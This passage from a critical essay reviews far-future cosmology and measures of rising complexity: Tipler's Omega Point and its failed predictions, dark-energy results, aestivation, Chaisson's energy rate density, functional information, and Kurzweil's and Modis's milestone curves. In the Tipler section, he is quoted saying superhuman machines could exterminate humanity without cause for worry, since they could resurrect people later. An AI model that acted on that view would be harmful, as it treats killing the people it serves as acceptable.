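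In their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow introduced the final anthropic principle, which holds that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and, once it has arisen, will never die out. The science writer Martin Gardner renamed it the "completely ridiculous anthropic principle." The final anthropic principle differs from Carter's principle that whatever we observe must be compatible with our existence. Our existence shows that life has not died out so far, but an observation selection effect is not evidence about whether life will survive next year, let alone forever.

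Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, asked what the universe would have to be like for life to continue to the end of time. His answer borrows the name of Teilhard's Omega Point, but it is a theory about gravity and computers. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Life spreads from its home planet and, shortly after the universe reaches its greatest size, occupies all of it.
2. The universe shrinks faster in some directions than in others. This makes some parts of the sky hotter than others, and life can draw energy from the difference. The supply grows without limit as the universe shrinks to nothing.
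3. Life steers the collapse. When the universe has shrunk by a factor of about 70 in one direction, light has had time to go all the way round in that direction. Life then makes the universe collapse in a second direction, then in a third, and repeats the cycle endlessly, so that no region loses contact with the rest.
4. Computation speeds up as the temperature rises. Infinitely many steps fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

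Tipler calls the final state the Omega Point. He expects it to have enough computing power to simulate everyone who has ever lived, which he calls the resurrection of the dead. For this to happen, a perfect simulation of a person would also have to be that person, and future beings would have to want to make one.

The steering is the least believable part of the physics. The physicist Charles Misner once suggested a similar series of collapses for the beginning of time, but he dropped the idea because a natural universe is extremely unlikely to behave that way. Tipler replies that collapse is chaotic, so life could choose the outcome with small pushes. But chaos also magnifies small mistakes, so life would have to know the universe's state with extraordinary precision and coordinate its pushes across all of space.

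### Tipler's predictions and the measurements

Tipler deserves credit for making predictions that could fail. He already called the theory falsifiable in his 1989 paper *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, and the book gives numerical predictions. The particle masses in the table below are in GeV; a proton's mass is about 1 GeV. The Hubble constant is how fast galaxies recede per unit of distance, in kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years).

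| Quantity | Tipler's prediction | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and fate of the universe | Closed, so it will collapse | Expansion found to be accelerating; space flat to within about half a per cent | Slight closure still possible, but no longer enough to cause collapse |
| Hubble constant | At most 45 | About 67 to 73, depending on the method | Wrong |
| Mass of the top quark | 185 ± 20 | About 172.5 | Within the range |
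| Mass of the Higgs boson | 220 ± 20 | About 125 | Wrong |

A closed universe curves back on itself, like the surface of a ball but with one more dimension. When Tipler wrote, cosmologists usually assumed that dark energy was zero, in which case a closed universe must collapse. With enough dark energy, a closed universe can expand forever, so showing that space is slightly curved would no longer prove him right.

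Tipler's prediction of the Higgs boson's mass came from an argument about how life could survive the collapse. The universe eventually becomes too hot for molecules, and life has to move its information into waves that fill all of space. To gain time for the move, life uses the Higgs field (the field that gives particles their mass) to slow the collapse. Tipler found that this works best if the Higgs boson is as heavy as possible, and he thought physics allowed a mass of at most 220 GeV. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found the particle in 2012, and its mass differs from 220 GeV by almost five times his stated margin.

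Tipler's correct prediction of the top quark's mass is weaker evidence for his theory than it seems. By his own account, experiments had already shown that the mass was probably between about 110 and 200 GeV, and his predicted range covers 35 of those 90 GeV. If all values in that window were equally likely, he had about a 39 per cent chance of being right even if his theory was false. The likelihood ratio in favour of the theory is therefore at most about 2.6, far too little to offset the failures.

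Tipler's predictions looked more successful for a while. In an interview published by Prisco (2002), he counted the top quark as a success and the Higgs boson as still open, since physicists then knew only that it was heavier than about 100 GeV. Some of his other predictions remain untested and may be untestable. For example, his second prediction is that the universe's final boundary is a single point, and he himself put a question mark after the word "testable".

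### Ellis's criticism and Tipler's revisions

The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed the book for *Nature* in 1994. He called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" and complained that it presented what looked like an undergraduate joke as a serious theory. The philosophical paper *Colonising the Galaxies* quotes these remarks, calls the review extremely savage and raises the possibility that Ellis had a religious motive. Ćirković, who is sympathetic to the study of the far future, is milder. He finds the religious language sometimes appropriate but mostly funny or absurd.

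"Pseudoscience" is a poor description of the predictions in the table above, because pseudoscientists do not usually publish a particle mass with a margin of error, but it better describes Tipler's confidence. In the book's dedication, he promises to show that the hope of universal resurrection "will be fulfilled". Yet he derived the predictions by assuming that life survives to the end of time, so their success would have given that assumption some support, and their failure should have reduced his confidence in it.

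Tipler has become more confident in his theory. In *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (Horgan, 2024), an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he says that "most of my predictions were wrong". He calls the main error the worst mistake of his life: he had realised that the universe must go through a period of acceleration, but had placed it in the collapsing phase. He now thinks that acceleration has a purpose, because it lets life control the expansion and spread through the whole universe before the collapse. He also says that the Omega Point, which he derived from an assumption in the book, follows from the known laws of physics.

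The new argument begins with Stephen Hawking's discovery that black holes slowly evaporate. Tipler argues that if one evaporated completely, information would be lost, which quantum mechanics forbids, so the universe must end before any black hole has finished evaporating. He then argues that horizons at the end would force the entropy of the universe towards zero, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. He concludes that there can be no horizons, and that life must be present to remove them.

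This argument fails at its first step if information can leave a black hole along with its radiation, because black holes could then evaporate without destroying information and the universe would not have to collapse. Most physicists who work on the problem now think information does escape, and Hawking changed his mind and agreed in 2004.

The accelerating expansion of the universe gives little support to Tipler's revised theory, because he fitted the theory to a result he already knew. He may be right that he made a mistake in his 1994 derivation, and it was legitimate to correct it. The physicist David Deutsch, who defended the physics of the Omega Point in 1997, later concluded that observation had ruled the theory out.

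Tipler offers a new test, based on his view that most of the background radiation left over from the Big Bang is not ordinary light. He built an apparatus to look for the difference, with money from the investor Peter Thiel, and he tells Horgan that he sees the expected signal every time. Independent groups would have to repeat the measurement before it could count as strong evidence, since cosmologists have studied this radiation closely for decades and treat it as light.

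Someone who fully believed the theory might make different choices today. Horgan asked Tipler whether artificial intelligence might destroy us. Tipler answered that superhuman machines could exterminate humanity if they wished, but that he was not worried, because they would know they could resurrect us later.

### What would change if dark energy changes

All this assumes we know what dark energy will do, and astronomers are less sure of that than they were. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a slight tendency for galaxies to lie a certain distance apart, and astronomers can use this distance as a ruler to trace how space has expanded. In March 2025, the DESI team released results from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. When the team combined these results with data on exploding stars and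 the background radiation, a model in which dark energy has recently been weakening fitted better than a cosmological constant.

The preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of exploding stars the team used. Physicists usually require 5 before they claim a discovery. Later in 2025, the astronomers behind the set that gave 4.2 recalibrated it, and the figure fell to 3.2. That November, a group led by Young-Wook Lee in Seoul corrected for the ages of the stars that explode and argued that the expansion is already slowing down. Other cosmologists doubt the correction. So there is a serious hint that dark energy changes, but it could still be a cosmological constant.

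Even a firm result would not tell us how the universe ends. The DESI team fits a simple formula to the past, and extending it into the future would mean projecting a trend without knowing its cause. Dark energy could fade to nothing, settle at a new positive value, or become negative and pull the universe back together. Theorists knew this long before DESI. *The Fate of the Accelerating Universe*, from 2001, analyses universes that contain both a changing form of dark energy and a negative cosmological constant. These universes always collapse eventually, whatever the shape of space and however small the negative constant, which might be too small for us to detect today.

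Physicists have also estimated when the collapse might come. A 2002 paper, *Supergravity, Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe*, found that in one model the universe could collapse within the next 10 to 20 billion years. The dark energy in that model came from an axion, a hypothetical and extremely light particle. In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) combine an axion with a cosmological constant and fit the model to the newer data. The fit favours a negative constant, and with the best-fitting values the universe lasts 33 billion years in total, which leaves about 20 billion. The data allow a wide range of other values, so this is an example of what might happen if the model is right, rather than a forecast.

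If dark energy fades to nothing, the horizon radiation has no fixed temperature and no longer rules out Dyson's plan. The problems of clocks, energy steps and finite memory would remain, and much would depend on whether analogue life is possible. If dark energy instead settles at a lower positive value, the minimum temperature would be lower but still above zero. Life could then have more thoughts than Krauss and Starkman allowed, but still a finite number.

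Collapse alone would not satisfy the conditions of Tipler's theory. The theory also requires a finite universe that curves back on itself, so that light can travel all the way round it, but a negative cosmological constant can make even a flat, infinite universe collapse. The universe would also have to grow vastly larger before collapsing to give life time to occupy all of it, and twenty billion years would not be nearly enough. The Higgs boson would still have the wrong mass for the mechanism in Tipler's book. A collapsing universe would more likely end as Dyson expected, with the background radiation growing hotter until nobody could escape it. This would limit the number of future lives far more severely than the cold of an expanding universe does.

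*Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) concludes that life cannot last forever under most models of dark energy. That is probably still fair, but the number of models on each side doesn't measure probability, because it depends on which models physicists have found interesting enough to write about.

### Sleeping until the universe is colder

If thinking takes less energy in the cold, an advanced civilization might wait for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. They offer it as one possible reason why we see no sign of other civilizations, which may have gathered their resources long ago and gone to sleep. They came to the idea by asking what future would be best for a civilization, and later used it to explain why we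 see no aliens.

The argument uses Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information releases at least k T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb it. The background radiation is now at about 3 kelvins. In a universe with a cosmological constant, it will eventually cool to about the temperature of the horizon, which is some 10^30 times colder. The same energy would then allow about 10^30 times as many erasures, so a civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible would have a very good reason to wait.

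This requires civilizations to care more about the total amount of computation they do than about doing any of it soon. They would also have to protect their resources while dormant, because stars burn up their fuel and distant galaxies move out of reach.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's principle but reject the conclusion. Erasing a bit means moving one bit of entropy somewhere else, but it doesn't have to go into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of things that are far below their maximum entropy and can absorb more. For example, a gas squeezed into one half of a box can take up entropy by spreading into the other half.

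A civilization can use such stores to erase bits one for one, and this rate does not improve when the sky gets colder. It can therefore compute now without giving up the enormous gain that aestivation seemed to promise. Bennett and colleagues allow that in the distant future the background may be the only place left to put entropy. Dyson's society would live in that future, so their reply does not affect his reason for slowing down as the universe cools. But it removes the main reason for a civilization to sleep today, while there are still stars to use.

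## Two attempts to measure rising complexity: energy flow and functional information

Dyson and Tipler asked how long intelligence could last once it exists, but neither showed that the universe tends to produce it. Anyone who thinks complexity is rising throughout the universe needs a measure of it that works for stars as well as animals. Researchers have proposed more than 40 measures of complexity.

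Two measures of complexity matter most here because their proponents apply them to everything from atoms to societies and argue that the measured quantities tend to rise. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures how fast energy flows through each gram of a system. A group led by the astrobiologist Michael Wong and the mineralogist Robert Hazen measures how small a share of the possible arrangements of a system's parts could do what the system does.

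### Energy per second per gram

Chaisson's energy rate density is the energy that passes through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. He gives it in ergs per second per gram. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, so one watt is ten million ergs per second. Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, lists these typical values, with an age for each kind of system:

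| System | Age (billions of years) | Energy rate density (ergs per second per gram) |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 | 0.5 |
| Sun | 5 | 2 |
| Earth's geosphere (its non-living layers) | 4 | 75 |
| Plants | 3 | 900 |
| Animals | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Human society | 0 | 500,000 |

The Sun emits about 4 × 10^33 ergs per second and has a mass of about 2 × 10^33 grams, so its value is about 2 ergs per second per gram.

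A 70-kilogram adult who eats 2,800 kilocalories a day takes in 11.7 million joules over 86,400 seconds. That is about 136 watts, or 1.36 × 10^9 ergs per second. Dividing by 70,000 grams gives about 19,400 ergs per second per gram, or 20,000 in round numbers, which is roughly ten thousand times the Sun's rate.

The figure for human society depends on which mass is counted. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. Dividing that by the mass of eight billion human bodies, at an average of 50 kilograms, gives 500,000. But society also includes buildings, roads and machines, and Solis (2023), in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, notes that Chaisson leaves out the buildings and roads. A team at the Weizmann Institute estimated in 2020 that everything people have made and still use weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing by that mass instead gives about 180, which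 is lower than the value for plants.

Chaisson divides energy flow by mass because total energy flow would rank every star above every animal, and he assumes that living things are more complex than stars. This reason is sensible, but he chose the measure partly to rank living things highly, so their high rank cannot count as a discovery.

### The rising curve and its cause

Chaisson plots each value against the date when that kind of system first appeared, on a scale where each step up multiplies the value by ten. The values rise from the Milky Way to human society. He finds similar rises within each kind of system. The newborn Sun had a value of about 1 and will reach about 120 as a red giant. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (Chaisson 2014) gives values for animals that rise from about 3,000 for fish and amphibians to 100,000 for some mammals and birds, and values for engines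 that rise from 100,000 in the industrial revolution to about 30 million for modern jet aircraft.

Chaisson thinks energy flow helps cause the rise in complexity as well as measure it. As the universe expanded, it developed differences in temperature and density that energy can flow across. A system in such a flow can become more ordered as long as it exports more disorder to its surroundings, so the second law of thermodynamics still holds. Each kind of system has a range of energy flow that suits it. A star, for example, collapses with too little and explodes with too much. Chaisson suggests that systems able to use more energy within their range tended to survive while others disappeared. He does not think this process has a goal, and he says there is no evidence that humans are its culmination.

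A reviewer of Chaisson's book *Cosmic Evolution* in American Scientist (2001) praised him for choosing a measurable quantity and measuring it. The reviewer followed the argument that structures which capture more energy will come to dominate, but found no clear account of why they should be especially complex. Chaisson accepts that order increases with energy flow only up to a point, beyond which the flow destroys the system. The reviewer concluded that his energy-flow values alone do not show that a human brain is more complex than the Sun.

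The curve also depends on which systems are included. Chaisson's 2011 article covers only systems that helped to produce life on Earth, and other systems of the same age would not fit the pattern. By his own figures, a star of ten solar masses has a value of 600 while it fuses hydrogen and 4,000 by the time it fuses oxygen. Such stars reached higher values than today's plants billions of years before plants existed. The date given for plants, three billion years ago, fits photosynthetic microbes, but land plants appeared less than 500 million years ago, after the first animals.

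### Candles, bacteria and computer chips

An ordinary candle burns about six grams of wax an hour and gives off about 70 watts. If it weighs 70 grams, its energy rate density is 10 million erg per second per gram, nearly 70 times the 150,000 that Chaisson gives for the human brain. He could reply that a flame lies beyond its optimum, but he would need a way to find the optimum that doesn't depend on already knowing which things are complex.

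Living things are a bigger problem for the measure, because it is supposed to rank them correctly. Solis collects several examples from *Cosmic Evolution*. The gut bacterium *E. coli* scores about a million and the soil bacterium *Azotobacter* about ten million, while the average plant scores 900. Bacteria are also far older than animals. Nobody knows how fast ancient bacteria used energy, but if they used it at even a fifth of the rate of *E. coli*, then bacteria that lived before brains evolved would score higher than the human brain.

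Chaisson explains that *Azotobacter* becomes dormant when food is scarce, that small organisms have a lot of surface for their volume, and that a single cell has to do all the work of staying alive. Solis answers that *E. coli* has no such dormant form. Even if Chaisson is right on every point, his explanations rely on food supply, size and activity rather than complexity.

The same factors distort the ranking of animals. A mouse uses several times as much energy per gram as a person, mainly because it is small. Birds score far above fish largely because they keep their bodies warm. An octopus, which can learn to open jars, is cold-blooded and scores well below a chicken. Chaisson rejects gene counts as a measure with good reason, because an apple has about 57,000 genes and a human about 22,300, but his own measure fails by the same standard.

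Solis mainly objects that Chaisson never compares the measure with an independent one, which makes the argument circular. For example, Chaisson once wrote that the Milky Way was as complex as the life in a tide pool or a tropical forest. He now thinks galaxies are simpler than most stars, partly because they score low on his measure. Yet a galaxy contains stars, along with planets, gas clouds and black holes, and we would normally expect the whole to be at least as complex as one of its parts.

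He also accepts that a computer chip is more complex than a brain. Solis quotes a value of 10^11 for a 1990s Pentium II chip, several hundred thousand times the brain's. The value again depends on what one weighs. A whole desktop computer that weighs 10 kilograms and draws 100 watts has a value of only 100,000.

### Efficient minds score low

Free energy, the part of an energy supply that can do useful work, should be what matters for building and maintaining a complex system. But Solis points out that Chaisson's figures count all the energy, including what the system wastes. An efficient system therefore looks simpler than a wasteful one that does the same things.

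This matters a great deal for intelligence. Suppose engineers built a machine that weighed as much as a brain and did everything a brain does at the same speed, but used 2 watts instead of 20. Most people would consider it a great advance, but on Chaisson's measure it would score a tenth as much as the brain, and less than the human body as a whole.

From the 1940s to about 2000, engineers doubled the number of calculations a computer could do with a given amount of energy roughly every year and a half, and the number has risen more slowly since. Computers still use a lot of power because people respond by doing far more calculations. The energy rate density of computers may therefore rise or fall, depending on how engineers divide the gains between using less power and doing more calculations.

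The measure also barely reflects what a mind is doing. Solis cites estimates that concentrating on a task adds at most about 5 per cent to the brain's energy use, so a mathematician scores about the same whether she is proving a theorem or daydreaming. Chaisson also compared four human activities and scored cycling highest, above sewing by hand. As Solis says, cycling takes more energy mainly because it uses the large leg muscles, though sewing needs much finer control.

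Chaisson's measure, energy rate density, can fail badly, as Dyson's plan for the far future shows. Dyson's society survives by cooling down and thinking slowly on less and less power. If its mass stays the same, its energy rate density falls in proportion to its power, even though the society is as complex as before by Dyson's own measure. If the plan worked, intelligence would last forever while the society's energy rate density fell towards zero.

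### Dissipative adaptation

In 2015 the physicist Jeremy England proposed a mechanism that might explain why matter comes to use more energy. He calls it dissipative adaptation. Imagine particles jostling in a warm liquid while light shines on them. Now and then a cluster absorbs enough energy to rearrange itself and then gives the energy off as heat. It is unlikely to go back the way it came, because it would have to gather that heat up again. Statistical physics gives the size of the effect:

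probability of a sequence of events / probability of its exact reverse = e^(heat released / kT)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. If the sequence releases 10 kT of heat, its reverse is about 22,000 times less likely. After many such steps, the particles may end up in an arrangement that seems designed to absorb energy from that light.

The equation compares a sequence with its own reverse. It does not show that particles will settle into whichever reachable arrangement gives off the most heat, and sometimes the opposite happens. In an experiment that England and colleagues published in 2021, groups of small flapping robots settled into the orderly motions in which the flapping disturbed them least.

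Dissipative adaptation may explain how some kinds of order begin in non-living matter, but it is not a general law requiring energy use to rise. A material can also absorb energy well without being complex, as black paint does.

### Counting the arrangements that work

In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak proposed a different kind of measure, called functional information. He was studying RNA, a chain molecule made from four kinds of chemical unit, or bases. Many different chains can sometimes do the same job, and he wanted a measure that accounted for this. Functional information is high when only a tiny fraction of the possible chains can do the job well enough.

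Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, apply the same formula to any system whose parts can combine in many ways:

I = -log2(M/N)

N is the number of possible configurations, and M is the number that perform the function at or above a chosen level. The result, I, is in bits.

There are 4^10 possible RNA chains of ten bases, which is 1,048,576 or 2^20. If, for example, 64 of these (2^6) can bind to a certain molecule with at least the required strength, the fraction is 1 in 16,384, or 2^-14, so the functional information is 14 bits. Picking a suitable chain at random would be as likely as tossing 14 heads in a row.

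Functional information reaches its maximum of 20 bits if we raise the required strength until only one chain qualifies, and falls to zero if we lower it until every chain qualifies. It therefore depends on the chosen function and level as well as on the molecule.

Wong and colleagues propose a law of increasing functional information. It states that the functional information of a system will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. The law has three conditions:

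1. The system has many parts that can combine in a very large number of ways.
2. Some process keeps producing new combinations.
3. Some combinations last longer or spread further because of what they do.

"Function" has a broad meaning here. For a mineral, it can simply be stability. Wong and colleagues describe three kinds of selection. In the first, things last because they resist change, as a crystal does. In the second, they last by keeping a process going, as a star does while it fuses hydrogen. The third favours systems that can keep developing new functions, as animals did when they evolved flight.

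### The evidence from RNA, digital organisms and minerals

The best measurements come from RNA. In a typical experiment, researchers put up to 10^16 random RNA chains into a tube coated with a target molecule. They keep the chains that stick, copy them with some mutations and repeat the process. After several rounds, the surviving chains bind much more strongly.

Selecting for strong binding unsurprisingly produces strong binding, but the rarity of the strongly binding chains is more interesting. Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, compared 11 kinds of RNA that bind to the same molecule. A tenfold increase in binding strength took about 10 more bits of information, which means that such chains were about a thousand times rarer. This finding about RNA could have come out differently, but it only relates strength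 to rarity and doesn't show that either must increase with time.

The second body of evidence comes from digital organisms, small computer programs that can copy themselves, mutate and compete. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, generated ten million programs of 300 instructions each and counted how often each one performed a simple logical operation. The best programs were extremely rare. The results also had gaps, probably because the programs used several methods, each with its own limit.

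Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) reports that functional information rose in this work as the programs evolved. However, Hazen and colleagues' results come from randomly generated programs, so they cannot show a rise over time. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) is more relevant because the digital organisms in its experiments did evolve. Selection acted strongly on the information in their code, and the study concludes that this information must increase in a fixed environment. It adds that information may not always have increased in the history of life, because of periods of extinction.

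Wong and colleagues point out that the universe's oldest minerals belonged to about 20 kinds, while geologists have identified more than 5,900 on Earth. The average mineral has also become more elaborate in its chemistry and structure. This is good evidence that Earth's minerals have become more varied and complex. But neither the number of kinds nor the intricacy of a crystal is functional information, which nobody has calculated for Earth's minerals as a whole, so the measure changes partway through the argument.

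Ordinary science already explains all three cases. Selection improves RNA and computer programs, and new physical and chemical conditions produce new minerals. If this evidence is about as likely without a new law as with one, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the evidence gives little support for a new law.

### Who chooses the function?

An enzyme may have high functional information for speeding up one reaction and none for speeding up another. Wong and colleagues accept this but deny that it makes the measure subjective, because researchers can specify the function and the environment objectively. They are right that the number doesn't depend on anyone's opinion once the function is fixed. But researchers can also choose the function after seeing which one improved.

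Cave fish that have lost their eyes show how this can happen. Their functional information for seeing has fallen, but their functional information for living in the dark has probably risen. The law covers only functions under selection, and Wong and colleagues say that other functions may decline. So the law is consistent with the fish losing their eyes, and would also have been consistent with the fish keeping them.

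In a 1967 experiment, Sol Spiegelman's laboratory selected RNA from a virus for how quickly it could be copied. By the 74th round, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length, along with the instructions it needed to infect bacteria. An RNA chain can hold at most 2 bits per base, so the maximum functional information it could hold also fell by 83 per cent. Wong and colleagues allow for this kind of shrinking and say that functional information for the selected function may still have increased. Even if it did, most people would say that the RNA had become simpler.

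The word "function" can also suggest something useful or good. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases*, which applies the idea to medicine, warns that the word may mislead. Tumour cells can become very good at surviving, and on this account their functional information for survival has increased, even though they are killing the patient.

### Can anyone count the configurations?

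A fairly small protein of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers can estimate the fraction that perform a function by testing a random sample, but only if the function is not too rare. With 10^14 random molecules, they will probably miss any function that needs much more than 47 bits of functional information.

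Wong and colleagues say calculating functional information is not feasible for most complex evolving systems. Hazen told Quanta Magazine that it is impossible even in principle for most physical objects, and that nobody can do it for a single living cell. He compares functional information to the motion of the asteroid belt, which is too complicated to calculate exactly, though we understand it well enough to steer spacecraft through the belt.

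The comparison does not help him much. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's position, estimate the margin of error, and check the prediction with a telescope. Nobody has given an approximate value for a cell's functional information, with a margin of error, that someone else could check.

### Could the law fail?

The physicist Sara Walker told Quanta Magazine that there is "no way to test it objectively", probably because most of the law follows from the definitions of its terms. Selection for a function means that better performers outlast worse ones. Better performance is usually rarer, and functional information is a measure of rarity.

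Selection alone does not imply that functional information will increase. If a population already performs a function as well as it can, selection only maintains that performance. Wong and colleagues therefore add the requirement that either the range of possible configurations grows or the demands on the system become stricter.

Harmful mutations can also build up faster than selection removes them. In 1990 the biologist Lin Chao reported an experiment in which he repeatedly restarted populations of a virus from a single individual. Harmful mutations accumulated, and on average the viruses became worse at reproducing. A defender could reasonably say that selection was too weak for the law to apply, but that reduces the law to the claim that functional information rises when selection is strong enough to raise it. To be useful, the law would have to specify in advance how strong selection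 must be. The second law of thermodynamics is much easier to test, because physicists can measure entropy, and a sustained fall in a closed system would refute it.

Wong and colleagues propose a test on Saturn's moon Titan. Sunlight breaks up methane in Titan's atmosphere, producing hydrogen and carbon compounds such as acetylene. The researchers suggest that acetylene on the surface might form graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that holds hydrogen well. The stored hydrogen could then help make new methane, which would make the cycle self-sustaining. NASA's *Dragonfly*, a robotic rotorcraft due to launch in 2028, could look for graphene there.

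Wong and colleagues helpfully name a substance a spacecraft could look for, but the test is weaker than it seems. They call graphene one possible outcome consistent with the law, so finding none would not refute it. Finding some would show that the chemistry is possible, but chemists might be able to explain it without a law about function. The result would be more informative if Wong and colleagues said beforehand how probable graphene is with and without the law.

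Several biologists object to the whole project, including Root-Bernstein (2024) in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answer that complexity can increase while many simple things remain, and that this increase does not put humans at the centre. The reply is logically sound, since the most complex organisms can become more complex while most organisms remain microbes. But it also means that we can infer little from the law about what a typical lineage will do.

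The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch is harsher. In a passage reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025), he complains that a small group of physicists, chemists and geologists set out in 2023 to rescue evolutionary science with grand new theories and laws. He has long argued that much of the complexity in animal and plant genomes built up because selection in small populations was too weak to remove it. If he is right, some of the best-known growth in biological complexity happened without selection for any function, and the proposed law does not explain it.

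Other researchers already treat the law as established. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* lists it among the principles of biology and gives the emergence of cognition as an example. These are strong claims to base on a quantity that nobody can calculate for a cell or a brain.

### Assembly theory

Walker and the chemist Lee Cronin have developed a rival approach, assembly theory, which avoids the problem of choosing a function. Its main quantity is the assembly index, the smallest number of steps needed to build an object from its basic parts when anything already built can be reused. The word ABRACADABRA has 11 letters, so joining them one at a time takes 10 steps. But if we build ABRA first and reuse it at the end, we need only 7. Assembly theory also counts copies, because a single elaborate molecule might be an accident, but a large number of identical ones suggests that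 something is making them.

Chemists can estimate a molecule's assembly index by breaking it up in an instrument and studying the pieces, which makes assembly theory easier to test than the law of functional information. Cronin and Walker's team reported in 2021 that only samples from living things or their products contained molecules with an index above about 15. Hazen, Wong and others replied in 2024 that some mineral structures formed without life should have equally high values. Laboratory measurements can help to settle this dispute.

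Even if Cronin and Walker are right, we can infer from a high index only that life or technology was probably involved. We can't infer whether anything was thinking, because a microbe can make molecules that pass the threshold.

### What the measures imply about intelligence

If Chaisson's measure, energy rate density, were a sound measure of complexity, the most complex things today would be computer chips, jet aircraft and some soil bacteria. Brains score high for living tissue, but things that cannot think also score near the top. A continuing rise in energy rate density would therefore not show whether future machines will be more intelligent or will only produce more heat.

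Functional information is more closely connected with intelligence than energy flow is. Wong and colleagues include information processing among the basic functions that help systems last. They describe a progression from memory, to predictions based on memory, to imagining things that have never happened, and suggest that competition can push organisms along it. They also think Chaisson's account is incomplete because it leaves out information processing. *The Beginning and the End* makes a related argument from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals: a system that can do more things can cope with more kinds of trouble, and intelligence is a very good way to increase what a system can do.

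This explains why intelligence can be useful, but the law applies equally to other useful abilities. Natural selection can increase the functional information of a virus that evades immune systems, a spore that survives boiling or a root that finds water. There may be no single scale on which to compare these with a clever animal. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, quoted in *The Beginning and the End*, points out that if one system can survive situations A, B and C and another can survive C, D and E, neither is simply more complex than the other.

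Quanta Magazine reports that if Hazen and Wong are right, complex and intelligent life should be widespread. Their idea might imply complex life on planets where life has already begun, provided that organisms there keep facing new selection pressures. Expecting intelligent life as well requires assuming that these pressures will usually include problems that only an intelligent creature can solve, and that the benefit of solving them will outweigh the disadvantages of a large brain.

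## Kurzweil, Modis and the curve of accelerating milestones

Chaisson and Wong's group looked for a trend by trying to measure how complex things are. Another way is to list the great events in the history of the universe and see whether the intervals between them are getting shorter. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made this approach famous in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, with graphs in which the intervals shrink steadily from billions of years to a few decades.

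### Six epochs and a law

Kurzweil divides history into six epochs, according to where information is stored:

1. Physics and chemistry: in the structure of atoms and molecules.
2. Biology: in DNA.
3. Brains: in patterns of nerve cells.
4. Technology: in the designs of machines and software.
5. The merger of technology and human intelligence: in minds that are partly biological and partly machine.
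6. The Universe Wakes Up: in matter and energy everywhere, as intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises what it finds for thinking.

The first four epochs describe the past. Kurzweil expects the fifth to begin with what he calls the Singularity, a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases his date for it, 2045, on the projected growth of computing power, not on the graphs of milestones. The sixth epoch also depends on how far and how fast anyone can travel, and on what future minds will want.

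Kurzweil explains the acceleration by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. An evolutionary process uses each better method it produces to develop the next one, which therefore arrives sooner. Animals with brains could learn within a lifetime instead of waiting for their genes to change, and engineers now use computers to design better computers. Any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects another to replace it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

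Kurzweil's best evidence is the price of computation, which has fallen enormously since about 1900 through five successive kinds of machinery. The trend is long and well measured, and the feedback he describes is a plausible cause. But it isn't a law in Popper's sense, because nothing guarantees that a new technology will always replace the last, or that tools will keep improving faster than problems get harder.

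Kurzweil extends the same pattern to the whole of history in his "Countdown to Singularity" graphs. The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. The points fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so that each step is a factor of ten. Critics had complained that he chose the events to suit his argument, so he also plotted fifteen lists compiled by other people. Another graph uses a single list by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis.

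### How Modis built his list

Modis published his list in 2002. He explains in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022) that he collected events from thirteen sources, grouped those close together in time, and averaged their dates. This gave him 28 milestones, beginning with the Big Bang and ending with the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. The sources included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and one that Modis had drawn up with a colleague.

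To get from dates to complexity, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, which gives

complexity added = importance / gap to the next milestone

With importance fixed, the complexity a milestone adds depends only on the gap before the next one, and a shorter gap means more complexity. The milestone that combines nuclear energy, the structure of DNA and the transistor came 45 years before the next one, while the first multicellular life came 570 million years before the next. On this measure, the twentieth-century milestone added about 13 million times as much complexity as multicellular life did, which few biologists would accept. The measure also makes the complexity an event adds depend on what happens afterwards, so the Internet would have added more if another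 great invention had followed it sooner.

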